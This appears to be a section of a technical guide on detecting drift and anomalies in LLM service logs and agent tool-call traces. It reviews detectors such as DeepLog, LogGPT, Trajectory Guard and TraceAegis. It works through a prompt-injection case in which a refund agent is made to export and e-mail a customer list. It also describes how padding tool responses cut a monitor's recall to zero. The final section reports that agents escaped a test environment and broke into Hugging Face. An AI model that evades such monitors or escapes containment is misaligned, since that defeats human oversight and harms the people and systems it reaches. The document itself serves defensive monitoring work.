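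Two Python libraries, Evidently and Alibi Detect, package many standard drift tests. Evidently has an Apache 2.0 licence and suits comparisons of live data. The operator gives it a reference table and a current one, and it tests each column, such as answer length or refusal rate, for a difference. For numeric columns in large tables, it defaults to a threshold on the distance between the two distributions instead of a p-value. This is sensible for an LLM log, because with 10,000 answers a day even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. For raw text, Evidently can train a classifier to tell old texts from new ones. The classifier would probably detect a change in what customers ask about, but Cai and colleagues' results suggest that it would miss a switch to a quantised model.

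Alibi Detect is closer to the methods in this section because it includes MMD with a permutation test. It also has versions for continuous streams, in which the operator chooses the expected time between false alarms. Its usual kernel compares lists of numbers, so the operator must first convert texts to embeddings. In 2024 Seldon, which develops Alibi Detect, moved new versions from Apache 2.0 to the Business Source License, a source-available licence that generally requires a commercial agreement for production use. Earlier versions remain under Apache 2.0, but a company that stays on one does not get later fixes.

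Neither library manages probes or reads log probabilities from a service, so the operator has to write that code or adapt research code. Gao and colleagues offer their test as a Python package, and DiFR has an open-source integration with vLLM, a widely used inference program. The code for log probability tracking, B3IT and both betting methods is also public. Log probability tracking is the simplest of these. A scheduled script that sends "x" to each copy every hour and stores the returned log probabilities would be enough to start.

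## Sequence models for event logs

The tests in the previous section check the model, but the software around it can also be faulty. Suppose an update to the example service's gateway makes it skip the guardrail for some requests. The gateway still receives each request, sends it to a model and returns the answer, so every line in the log looks normal and only the sequence is wrong. To find such a fault, a detector has to learn which events usually follow which.

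### Turning messages into log templates

Much software writes its log as plain text, with lines such as "Request 8f2c sent to deployment shop-chat-07". A log template is such a message with its variable parts removed, here "Request * sent to deployment *", and it counts as one type of event. A program called a parser finds the templates. Drain, one of the most popular parsers, handles each message in four steps:

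1. Split the message into words and go to the branch for messages with that number of words.
2. Within that branch, go to the smaller branch for messages with the same first word.
3. Compare the message with each template stored there, and calculate the share of positions at which the words are identical.
4. If the best share reaches a threshold, often 0.4, assign the message to that template and replace the words that differ with a wildcard. Otherwise, store the message as a new template.

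The first two steps make Drain fast, because each message is compared with only a few templates.

Two "sent" messages with different request and deployment numbers match in four of six positions, or 0.67, so they share a template. But the threshold of 0.4 can also merge events with opposite meanings. "Guardrail privacy passed request 8f2c" and "Guardrail privacy blocked request 91ab" match in three of five positions, or 0.6. Drain would combine them into "Guardrail privacy * request *", and a detector that uses only templates could no longer distinguish a blocked request from one that passed. A threshold of 0.65 would separate these two and still merge the "sent" messages.

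Parsers can extract very different numbers of templates from the same log. *LogGPT* (Han, Yuan and Trabelsi, 2023) reports 396 templates from running Drain on the log of BlueGene/L (BGL), a supercomputer. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (Xiao, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,746 from the same log, using a parser based on Drain. The teams may have treated addresses and identifiers differently before parsing.

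An operator with structured records can often skip parsing, since OpenTelemetry's span names and LiteLLM's guardrail outcomes already identify types of event. Plain-text messages from the gateway and the inference software still need a parser. The operator then groups the events by request or session, for example with LiteLLM's `trace_id`, because a busy service's logs mix lines from many requests.

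### A table of transitions

The simplest sequence model counts how often each event follows each other event. For 1,000 normal requests at the example service, the counts might be:

| Event | Next: passed | Next: blocked | Next: sent | Next: timed out | Next: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 980 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed guardrail | 0 | 0 | 980 | 0 | 0 |
| Sent to model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 980 |
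| Timed out | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

A request that skips the guardrail produces the sequence "received", "sent", "answered". In the table, "sent" never follows "received", so this step has a probability of zero. That would make the score infinite, so the operator adds one imaginary observation to each cell, which raises the probability to 1 ÷ 1,005. The step's surprise, calculated as for perplexity, is then −ln(1 ÷ 1,005), or 6.9.

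In an ordinary request, no transition has a surprise above 0.03. If a request times out once, its transition from "sent" to "timed out" has a surprise of −ln(21 ÷ 1,005), or 3.9. If the operator scores each request by its most surprising transition and sets the threshold at 5, the skipped guardrail raises an alert and the timeout doesn't.

The table scores each event using only the one before it. Suppose the gateway should stop retrying after three timeouts, but a bug makes it retry forever. Both transitions in the loop, from "sent" to "timed out" and back, are in the table, so the request never scores above 3.9. A table could use the last ten events instead of one, but with six event types it would need about 60 million rows, nearly all of them empty.

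### DeepLog

DeepLog, published in 2017, replaces the table with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward. It learns from normal sessions only. For each position, the network reads the previous *m* events and estimates the probability of every possible next event. Training adjusts the network to maximise the average of

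ln p(next event | previous *m* events)

over the normal sessions, which is the same as minimising the average surprise.

DeepLog ranks all event types by their estimated probability of coming next and flags a new event as an anomaly if it is not among the top *k*. Suppose the training log includes some requests that timed out three times. After a third timeout, the network might give "gave up" a probability of 95 per cent and "sent" 3 per cent. Setting *k* = 1 would then flag an endless retry at its fourth attempt, while *k* = 2 would let it pass. But *k* = 1 would also flag every ordinary timeout, because "answered" is always the most likely event after the first "sent".

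The rule uses only the ranking, so the same *k* can be too strict at one point in a session and too lenient at another. The second most likely event has a probability of 2 per cent after "received" and a probability near zero after "passed guardrail", yet *k* = 2 accepts both. Where twenty events are about equally likely, *k* = 2 would flag most normal activity. An operator can avoid this by setting a threshold on surprise instead of rank, as in the transition table.

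DeepLog also has a separate LSTM that predicts the values the parser removes and the time since the previous event (Wijesinghe and Hemmati, 2023, *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software*). It flags an event if the prediction error is outside the usual range. At the example service, this could catch an answer that took 40 seconds even though all the events came in the right order.

### LogBERT and LogGPT

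LogBERT (2021) uses a transformer trained on normal sessions. During training, it hides random events and learns to predict them from the events before and after. Training also pulls the numerical representations of normal sessions towards a common centre, so that abnormal ones should lie further away. To score a new session, LogBERT hides some of its events and counts how many are not among its likeliest predictions. It flags the session as anomalous if the count exceeds a limit. Because LogBERT uses later events as well as earlier ones, it works best on finished sessions and is less suitable for stopping one in progress.

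LogGPT returns to predicting the next event, but it reads the whole session so far instead of a short window. It is a very small version of GPT-2 that has six layers, represents each event with 60 numbers, and learns from event types, not text. Han and colleagues noticed that the first round of training teaches the network to make the actual event as probable as possible, while detection checks only whether that event is among the *k* most probable. They therefore added a second round, using reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the actual event is in the top *k* and −1 when it isn't. They set *k* to half the number of event types in the training data and flag the whole session as anomalous if any event falls outside the top *k*.

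Han and colleagues trained each method on 5,000 normal sessions from each of three public datasets. HDFS is the log of a distributed file system that ran on Amazon's cloud, with one session for each block of stored data. BGL and Thunderbird come from supercomputers. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Method | HDFS | BGL | Thunderbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest on event counts | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
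| PCA on event counts | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| DeepLog | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| LogBERT | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| LogGPT without reinforcement learning | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| LogGPT | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Reinforcement learning helped mainly on HDFS, where recall rose from 79 to 92 per cent and precision fell from 93 to 88 per cent. On Thunderbird, PCA, which ignores the order of events, did better than DeepLog and LogBERT. Good results on such datasets therefore don't prove that a detector has learned anything about order.

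Open-source code exists for all these methods. Drain3 is a Python version of Drain that updates its templates as messages arrive. Loglizer includes PCA, the isolation forest and the one-class SVM for event counts, and Deep-loglizer includes DeepLog and a related method, LogAnomaly. LogBERT's code is in a GitHub repository called `logbert`, and Nokia hosts the code for LogGPT. An unrelated system, also called LogGPT, sends log messages to GPT-3.5.

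### Repeated sessions in HDFS

Han and colleagues chose their training sessions at random from the whole log, a common practice that can inflate results when sessions repeat. HDFS has 575,061 sessions but only 29 types of event. Xiao and colleagues found that 99.96 per cent of these sessions contain exactly the same number of each event as some other session, and 98.09 per cent have the same events in the same order as another session. With a random split, nearly every test session matches one in the training data, so a detector can score well by memorizing the training sessions.

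To find out how much this matters, Xiao and colleagues tested six detectors on HDFS and BGL, first with random splits and then with harder ones. For the harder splits, they kept HDFS sessions with the same event counts on the same side, and divided BGL into windows of 100 lines, training on the first 70 per cent and testing on the rest. All six detectors learned from examples labelled normal or anomalous, unlike DeepLog, LogBERT and LogGPT, which learn only from normal sessions. Three used event counts, one used an LSTM on the order of events, and two used word embeddings of the templates. Two of the six use XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones.

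| Average precision | HDFS, random | HDFS, patterns kept apart | BGL, random | BGL, past to future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, logistic regression | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |
| Counts, random forest | 1.000 | 0.743 | 0.998 | 0.388 |
| Counts, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| Order, LSTM | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Words, logistic regression | 0.982 | 0.725 | 0.916 | 0.205 |
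| Words, XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |

With random splits, the choice of detector hardly seems to matter on HDFS. When the training and test sets share no patterns, logistic regression, the simplest method, has the highest average and the LSTM is near the bottom. These averages are uncertain because the results depend heavily on which patterns are in the test set. The LSTM's average precision had a standard deviation of 0.21 across five runs.

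The LSTM in this comparison is small and trained for at most five rounds, so its result isn't a score for DeepLog. Other evidence suggests that DeepLog has a similar problem. *TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) first tested its version of DeepLog on normal sequences that were also in the training data and reported an F1 of 0.913. With separate test data, F1 fell to 0.698. Half of the test cases were anomalies, so flagging every case would have scored 0.667. But the test was small, with 240 training sequences per dataset and 120 test cases in total.

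### New event types in BGL

On BGL, the LSTM's average precision fell from 0.946 with a random split to 0.236 when all its training data came before the test data. Random ranking would score about 0.10. Repetition again explains part of the drop, since 88 per cent of the test windows in the random split matched the event counts of a training window. Changes in the log explain the rest. Of BGL's 2,746 templates, 1,222 first appeared in the test period, and 55.5 per cent of the anomalous test windows contained at least one of these new templates.

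The count-based detectors and the LSTM replaced every new template with the same "unknown" event, so a harmless new message and a new hardware error looked identical. The two word-based detectors could still use familiar words in the new messages, which probably helped XGBoost reach 0.676, the best result. But 418 of the new templates contained no familiar words. When Xiao and colleagues also trained the embeddings on the later templates, without their labels, the result rose to 0.796.

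DeepLog, by contrast, would treat any event type absent from training as a miss unless the operator maps it to a known type, because a new type can never be among the top *k* predictions. This might catch many of BGL's anomalies, but every software update that adds a harmless message would also cause false alarms.

The results also depended on the parser's settings and the test period. As Xiao and colleagues raised the parser's similarity threshold from 0.3 to 0.5, the average precision of XGBoost on words fell from 0.741 to 0.631. In an earlier test period, when anomalies were rarer, XGBoost did better on counts (0.902) than on words (0.838). Xiao and colleagues also cite a 2024 review by Landauer and colleagues, which documents how the labels and structure of the common log datasets affect the detection task. A label in HDFS applies to a whole session, while Xiao and colleagues count a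 BGL window as anomalous if any of its 100 lines is an alert, so precision on the two datasets can't be compared directly.

### Logs from a business application

Wijesinghe and Hemmati studied a company's software on Amazon's cloud, which may be the closest published case to a young LLM service. The application handles about 100 user requests a day, the same as an average API key at the example service. Its two-month log has only 170,566 lines, compared with 11 million for HDFS, but 142 templates, compared with 53 for their version of HDFS. The developers also change the log messages often.

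Wijesinghe and Hemmati tested DeepLog, LogBERT and LogAnomaly, all trained only on normal sessions. LogAnomaly extends DeepLog by checking relationships between counts, such as whether a session closes every file it opens, and by matching each new template to the most similar known one.

On the company's log, LogAnomaly had an F1 of 77.2 per cent and DeepLog 77.0 per cent when they were trained on earlier data and tested on later data. Both did worse with a random split, where LogAnomaly reached 70.3 per cent. A split by time therefore doesn't always lower the score. This differs from the results on BGL, and the sample is too small to explain why. LogBERT did far worse on the company's log than on HDFS, where it had the best F1 under both kinds of split.

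The company's experts identified four types of anomaly. DeepLog and LogAnomaly found every case of the three types with long sessions, which averaged 109 to 170 events. LogBERT found none of these and only some of the fourth type, whose sessions averaged seven events. A search for words such as "error" and "failure" did much worse than any of the models, partly because harmless sessions can contain those words and an incomplete session may contain none of them.

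DeepLog's results vary widely between studies. On HDFS, Han and colleagues report an F1 of 0.82, while Wijesinghe and Hemmati got 0.415 when they split the data by time. In that test DeepLog found every anomaly, but only about a quarter of its alerts were correct. An operator can't predict a service's false alarm rate from either study and has to measure it on the service's own log.

### Detectors based on large language models

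A pretrained language model represents "connection refused" and "could not reach host" as similar in meaning, even if only one of them was in the training log, which makes it attractive for logs whose wording changes. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers on using language models to analyse logs, nearly half of them on anomaly detection. Some methods use a model such as BERT only to turn messages into embeddings, which can make a parser unnecessary. Others compare a new session with similar normal sessions retrieved from past logs, or prompt a chat model to judge whether the session looks abnormal.

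Chat models can also explain an alert in words, which DeepLog can't. The review warns that these explanations can sound coherent even when the log hardly supports them, and recommends tying each one to specific log lines. It also lists cost, delay and privacy as obstacles. Most of the research, according to the review, relies on a few public datasets, especially HDFS and BGL. The problems of repetition therefore apply to much of this work too.

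Chat models can be very poor at detecting log anomalies when they are given no examples. Patel and colleagues gave several models five-line log excerpts, half of which were anomalous. Mistral-Small, an open model with 22 billion parameters, labelled at least 98 per cent of the excerpts from three of the four datasets as anomalous. Its accuracy on those three datasets was about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, although its F1 was 0.67 or higher.

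Results improved greatly on some datasets when each prompt also included the three most similar past cases with their correct labels. On BGL, F1 rose to between 0.92 and 0.94 for the two main models, but on HDFS it never exceeded 0.687. Patel and colleagues suggest that five-line excerpts split up lines from the same HDFS session. The method also needs labelled cases, and because BGL is so repetitive, some of the retrieved cases may have been near-copies of the case being classified.

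At August 2026 prices, Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $0.94 per 1,000 excerpts without past cases and $2.15 with them. If each of the example service's 200,000 daily requests produced one excerpt, checking them all would cost $188 a day without past cases or $430 with them. Running a model on the operator's own hardware avoids this fee and keeps the log in-house, but the operator has to pay for the hardware.

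A cheaper design calls the language model only for cases that a simpler method can't classify. *KRONE* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits each session into short pieces according to the component that wrote the messages and what it was doing. Pieces that match known normal patterns pass immediately, and a language model examines the rest. The system stores each verdict for reuse and stops checking a session as soon as it finds an abnormal piece. It used the language model on 1.1 to 3.3 per cent of the test data, and its F1 was about 10 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods. At the example service, the same share would be 2,200 to 6,600 requests a day, or about $5 to $14 at the higher price above. The saving would be smaller for a more varied log, because patterns would repeat less often.

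### Event order in LLM services

The experiments in this section used logs from file systems, supercomputers and other conventional software, not from services that run language models. The approach should still apply to the example service's gateway, where a few types of event occur in a nearly fixed order. The same models can also treat an agent's tool calls as events.

The set of event types is much less likely to be stable. Customers add tools, operators replace models, and a new version of OpenTelemetry's conventions can rename fields. If the event includes the name of the model or deployment, every replacement creates a new type. Prompts and answers don't belong in a parser, because Drain would create new templates for free text almost endlessly. The operator can reduce the problem by defining broader types, such as "sent to model" for all models, and storing the exact name as a separate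 value. But if the types are too broad, the detector can't distinguish a passed guardrail from a blocked one.

A detector trained on one company's log may not work on another's. Xiao and colleagues trained XGBoost on HDFS and tested it on BGL, using word embeddings learned only from HDFS templates. About 92 per cent of the BGL templates contained no words from the HDFS templates, and average precision was 0.19, compared with 0.10 for random ranking. For the same reason, two customers whose applications use different event names may need separate baselines.

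Before training a neural network, the operator can count how many of this week's event sequences already appeared last month. If nearly all did, a list of known sequences will catch the same skipped guardrail an LSTM would, and an analyst can see at once which step is missing. If few did, the event types are probably too narrow, or the sessions vary so much that the operator needs a model that can generalise. Either way, the test sessions should be later than the training sessions, and the operator should report results separately for sequences absent from the training data.

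## Anomaly detection on agents' tool-call traces

A gateway logs the same few events in nearly the same order for every request. An agent's log is harder to learn because the agent's next tool call depends on the task and on the text that previous tools returned. Some of that text comes from strangers, as it did for the online shop's refund agent.

### A refund session with two extra steps

The table shows the hijacked refund session step by step. The hidden instructions added steps 4 and 5, and the other four steps make up a normal refund:

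| Step | Tool | Arguments | Characters returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_message` | message 771 | 640 |
| 2 | `get_order` | order 58213 | 410 |
| 3 | `check_policy` | order 58213 | 220 |
| 4 | `export_customers` | all customers | 95 |
| 5 | `send_email` | outside address, exported file | 30 |
| 6 | `issue_refund` | order 58213, original card | 60 |

A metadata detector uses the tool names, the number of calls and the lengths of the responses. If the shop trained it only on refund sessions, steps 4 and 5 don't appear in its training data, and it raises an alert. If the shop trained one detector on the refund and marketing agents together, all six tools appear in the training data and only their combination is unusual.

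Another detector might embed each step and average the embeddings. Suppose, for simplicity, that refund steps have the embedding (1, 0) and marketing steps have (0, 1). The average for this session is (0.67, 0.33), and its cosine similarity to a normal refund session is 0.89. In a 20-step session with the same two marketing steps, the similarity would be 0.99, so the two steps become harder to detect as the session gets longer.

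An order-aware model, such as the next-event predictors in the previous section, scores each step based on the steps before it. It gives `export_customers` a probability near zero after `check_policy`, however long the session is.

Suppose an attacker sends the agent two other messages. One makes it issue the refund before checking the policy, and the other makes it send the refund to a stranger's card.

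| Attack | Tool names and counts | Averaged embedding | Order of tool names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export and e-mail added | Two tools new to this agent | Small shift | Unusual step after the policy check |
| Refund before policy check | No change | Almost no change | Wrong order |
| Refund to a stranger's card | No change | Very small shift | No change |

To catch the stranger's card, a detector has to look at the arguments of a single call.

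### Comparing the steps with the task

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) first tried ordinary outlier detectors on averaged embeddings. When these did badly, Advani built a network that processes the steps in order and also compares them with the task.

The network embeds the task and each step with MiniLM, the small encoder from the section on embeddings. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, reads the steps and compresses them to 128 numbers. Another GRU tries to rebuild the steps from those numbers, which makes the pair an autoencoder. A separate small network compresses the task to 128 numbers as well. Training on 5,752 normal traces minimises

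loss = contrastive loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss

The reconstruction loss is the average squared difference between the original steps and the rebuilt ones. The contrastive loss is

max(0, distance from the task to its own steps − distance from the task to another task's steps + 1)

If a refund task is 0.4 from its own steps and 1.8 from the steps of a marketing task, the contrastive loss is zero and doesn't change these distances. If the distances are 0.9 and 1.2, the loss is 0.7, and training moves the refund task closer to its own steps and away from the marketing steps. A step that exports a customer list should therefore lie too far from the refund task, and a refund issued before the policy check should be hard to reconstruct. On validation data, the network had an F1 of 0.82 with the contrastive loss alone, 0.75 with the reconstruction loss alone and 0.92 with both.

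Advani created the anomalies by asking GPT-5 to insert one to three unsuitable steps into normal traces. In one example, an agent that should be changing a customer's phone plan also searches for new applications to download. The test set had 836 altered traces and 1,000 normal ones.

| Detector | F1 | Time per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as judge | 0.95 | 603 ms |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 32 ms |
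| GPT-4o Mini as judge | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek V3.2 as judge | 0.85 | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini as judge | 0.81 | 892 ms |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.69 | not reported |
| One-class SVM | 0.55 | not reported |
| Isolation forest | 0.53 | under 1 ms |

A detector that flagged every trace would have a precision of 46 per cent (836 ÷ 1,836) and a recall of 100 per cent, for an F1 of 0.63. On averaged embeddings, the isolation forest and the one-class SVM had a lower F1 than that, and the variational autoencoder's was only slightly higher. An isolation forest on a table of tool counts might be better at catching the customer export.

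The judges are language models that label a session "good" or "anomaly" based on the task and the steps. Trajectory Guard was 17 to 27 times as fast, but Gemini was more accurate, and newer models may be more accurate still. The difference in speed hardly matters for a nightly audit. Checking 10,000 sessions would take 27 minutes with Trajectory Guard on an ordinary processor (161 milliseconds each) and 100 minutes with Gemini. A half-second delay matters more if the agent has to wait for a verdict before every step.

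Advani acknowledges that using anomalies generated by GPT-5 may make the evaluation circular. In both examples in the paper, the altered trace is also two steps longer than the original, so a detector might catch some anomalies by length alone. On attacks and failures from two outside collections, recall was 86 and 92 per cent, but neither contained normal traces, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100. F1 fell from 0.96 for traces of two to five steps to 0.87 for those of eleven or more, because 128 numbers can't hold a long sequence and even normal long traces are rebuilt poorly.

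The network trains only on normal traces, but Advani used altered traces to help choose the threshold. A team with no examples of anomalies would have to create some or guess the threshold.

### Tool names against contents

Many operators log only the names of tools. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured what they lose by not logging content. The main data came from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark with 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions on 80 tasks. The metadata features were the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of its arguments. The content features were embeddings of the arguments and the response.

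| Detector | Features | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | Metadata | 0.640 |
| GraphSAGE | Content | 0.917 |
| Logistic regression | Content | 0.917 |
| Random forest | Content | 0.974 |
| XGBoost | Content | 0.975 |

GraphSAGE is a neural network for graphs. Here each tool call is a node, linked to the next call and to any later call whose arguments reuse text from its response. GraphSAGE's metadata result varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.11). The paper also attributes the same 0.640 to GAT, another graph network, which reached 0.891 with content, so the gap is large whichever network produced the 0.640.

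The graph contributed little. XGBoost and the random forest, which both combine many decision trees, used only the average and maximum of each embedding coordinate over the session. The maximum may help because a single odd step can set it, whereas averaging dilutes that step.

Zavrak's detectors are supervised, which explains why decision trees did so well here when the isolation forest failed on embeddings. XGBoost learned from thousands of labelled attacks which coordinates matter, while an isolation forest picks them at random. An operator who has only normal logs can't expect the same results.

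Zavrak also tested whether pre-training on normal sessions could replace some of the labels. A network first learned to recognise two altered copies of the same normal session as a pair, and then trained on labelled sessions. With a tenth of the labels, pre-training lowered the AUROC on RAS-Eval from 0.80 to 0.69. With all the labels, the AUROC was 0.94 with or without it. Pre-training helped only on ATBench, a collection of shorter sessions with subtler attacks, and only with 1 per cent of the labels, when both versions performed close to chance.

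ATBench was difficult for every detector. The random forest was the best there, with an AUROC of 0.78.

How the data was split mattered almost as much as the features. With a random split, sessions for the same task appear in the training and test data. Each task uses its own few tools, so a detector can learn that sessions with a certain tool and response length are usually attacks. The random split raised the AUROC from 0.640 to 0.898 on metadata and from 0.891 to 0.992 on content. The figures in the table come from tests on tasks that were absent from training.

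Even with separate tasks, a content detector may partly recognise the style of the model behind the attacks, because all the attacks in RAS-Eval came from one language model and the normal sessions came from eight. Zavrak checked that metadata couldn't identify the model, but could not rule out that embeddings could.

Attackers can also manipulate metadata. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) describes a GRU trained on tool names and simple measurements such as response length. In the training data, attacked sessions tended to have shorter responses. Adding 1,200 characters to the tool response that carried the attacker's text in each attacked session reduced the GRU's recall from 68 per cent to zero. The paper does not test whether the longer text would still fool the agent.

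### Changes to a single argument

The redirected refund is the hardest of the shop's three attacks to detect, and Zavrak's results are consistent with this. In one test run, GraphSAGE caught 87 per cent of the attacks that altered both a tool's arguments and its response, 82 per cent of those that altered only the response, and 37 per cent of those that altered only the arguments. The last figure comes from just 57 sessions, but there is a plausible explanation for it. Replacing one card number or file path with another hardly changes the meaning of the text, so the embedding stays almost the same.

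A detector can instead check where an argument's value came from. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) records whether each value was in the user's prompt or in another tool's output, and whether that tool is trusted. The agent supplies this information in extra fields, which Agent-Sentry removes before the tool runs. Agent-Sentry blocks actions that don't match known legitimate patterns. In the shop's normal sessions, the card number for a refund always comes from the order record. A card number that comes from the shopper's message is a clear anomaly, even though it looks much like any other card number.

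A simple version of this check can run on ordinary logs. For each card number, e-mail address or account in a tool call, a script can search the earlier responses in the trace and note which tool returned it first. This works for exact copies but misses values that the agent has reformatted.

### Learning the usual order of tools

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) combines the order of the tools with conditions on their contents. It learns only from normal traces, so it is closer to one-class training than Zavrak's detectors.

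Suppose the refund agent sometimes reads the message first and sometimes looks up the order first, but always checks the policy next and issues the refund last. TraceAegis would learn this as follows:

1. Assign each tool the earliest position it has in any trace. `read_message` and `get_order` both start in first place.
2. Close the gaps to get levels. The message and the order share level 1, `check_policy` is on level 2 and `issue_refund` on level 3.
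3. Split each trace into short paths with one tool per level. A normal refund gives `read_message` → `check_policy` → `issue_refund` and `get_order` → `check_policy` → `issue_refund`.
4. Have a language model describe when each path is appropriate, and merge the descriptions from similar traces into one rule.

A new session raises an alert if it contains an unknown path. If all its paths are known, a language model checks whether the session meets the conditions for those paths. In the paper's example of a medical agent, the rule for sending a patient to orthopaedics lists knee pain and arm pain, so a referral to psychiatry for back pain would fail the check. For the shop, a condition might require the refund to go to the card that paid for the order.

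Because TraceAegis splits the traces, it doesn't need a list of every complete sequence. For example, a patient with two complaints may visit two departments in either order, and TraceAegis treats this as two familiar paths.

The researchers tested it on simulated agents for a clinic and a purchasing department, with 300 abnormal traces for each. For comparison, they asked the same language models to judge the traces directly. The table gives F1 scores.

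| Language model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone | TraceAegis, purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

On the purchasing agent, TraceAegis found all 150 traces with an unfamiliar sequence, whichever model it used. With DeepSeek-V3, it found 130 of the 150 traces with a familiar sequence but wrong contents. The reported precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 3 per cent of normal clinic traces and 7 per cent of normal purchasing traces. The levels matter more than the conditions, since F1 on the clinic agent with DeepSeek-V3 fell to 0.76 without the levels and to 0.91 without the conditions.

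Liu, Ruan and colleagues also report a test at a technology company, where an internal team attacked an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 manipulated sequences, a recall of 94.3 per cent. The researchers call this figure accuracy, but it counts only attacks. In one of the manipulated sequences, a hidden payload in a configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying the findings.

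All of these agents, like the shop's refund agent, follow a fairly fixed workflow. A general coding assistant probably doesn't, and many of its legitimate sessions would contain new paths.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A forty-step session is a lot for an analyst to read after an alert, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the detector in *TrajAD* to identify the first bad step as well as flag the trace. The detector is Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA. It takes a trace as input and outputs a verdict and a step number.

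The training data needed traces with a known error at a known step. The researchers took correct traces, damaged one step in each, and had a language model continue from there as if the error had really happened. The damage was of three kinds:

- faulty reasoning or a wrong tool call
- useless steps, such as loops and detours
- carrying on when the task was already finished or impossible

This produced 31,742 abnormal traces, each paired with its original. Human reviewers checked a sample of 500 and agreed with the recorded error step in 94.5 per cent of cases.

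Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for abnormal and normal traces, from 70 to 82 per cent. Its accuracy in locating the step with the error rose much more, from 6 to 54 per cent. To count as correct, the model had to give the exact step and a description that resembled the real error. The researchers added the description requirement after noticing that models could reach about 71 per cent on the step number alone, often by guessing.

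A model twice the size did slightly worse after the same training. When the researchers trained without any tasks in simulated physical environments and then tested on them, macro-F1 was 83 per cent, almost the same as with those tasks included, but the share of correctly located errors fell from 53 to 38 per cent.

TrajAD looks for mistakes, not attacks, and like Zavrak's classifiers it needs labelled anomalies. It might detect the refund agent looking up the same order five times, which costs money but harms nobody. TrajAD suggests checking a trace every few steps and, after an alert, returning the agent to the point before the error. That works for a draft document, but an e-mail containing the shop's customer list can't be unsent, so the check would have to come before the agent sends it.

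### New tools and unfamiliar attacks

A detector that relies on tool names may fail when agents are given new tools. Abbasi and colleagues measured this on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions, by hiding tool names from detectors after training. Their GRU's AUROC fell from 0.94 with all names known to 0.67 with none known, and its false positive rate rose from 4.5 to 74 per cent. A plain logistic regression that had never used tool names kept an AUROC of 0.83. In their tests, using tool names no longer helped once about half of the calls were to unknown tools.

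The GRU replaces every unknown tool with the same placeholder, which never appeared in training, so the model could not learn what it means. Replacing a random fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training raised the AUROC with no known tools to 0.79, while the false positive rate stayed between 5 and 7 per cent.

Detectors did worse when moved to a different benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, a set of recorded runs in which real language models encountered planted instructions meant to hijack them. All five scored an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The same types of detector scored 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the attacks were detectable.

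The wording of the data explains much of this. On AgentDrift, a detector based on word frequencies was nearly perfect, partly because "2026" appeared in 74 per cent of normal training sessions and only 5 per cent of attacked ones. On AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in almost every successful attack and in no normal session. A detector can therefore score very well by finding such phrases, without learning anything about how a hijacked agent behaves.

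This makes Zavrak's high scores harder to interpret, because they also come from training and testing within one collection. The shop could get a better estimate by staging attacks against a test copy of its own refund agent and keeping some types of attack and some tools out of the training data.

### Language models as judges of each action

AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta for using a language model as a judge, did transfer, and it needs no training on either benchmark. The model receives the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and judges whether the latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. It doesn't see the tools' responses, so planted instructions can't reach it unless the agent copies them into a tool-call argument. TraceAegis lacks this protection because its language model reads the responses.

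Abbasi and colleagues ran the prompt on two models and flagged a session if the judge objected to any step.

| Judge | AgentDojo: hijacked flagged | AgentDojo: normal flagged | AgentDrift: attacked flagged | AgentDrift: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 17% | 85% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88% | 4% | 87% | 31% |

On AgentDojo, both judges had an AUROC of 0.93, but this may be optimistic because Meta had evaluated the prompt on that benchmark. If one session in fifty were hijacked, about one in ten of Llama's alerts would be correct, compared with about one in three of Claude's. On AgentDrift, where about a quarter of the harmless sessions were deliberately difficult, Claude raised more false alarms than Llama, so which judge is better may depend on the traffic.

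The method also needs one model call per step, or six for the hijacked refund session. Clear tool names help the judge. Hiding the names on AgentDrift lowered Llama's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.77, so `export_customers` is a better name than `tool_17` for security as well as maintenance.

### Signals in the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigations of the incident describe several traces the agents left in logs.

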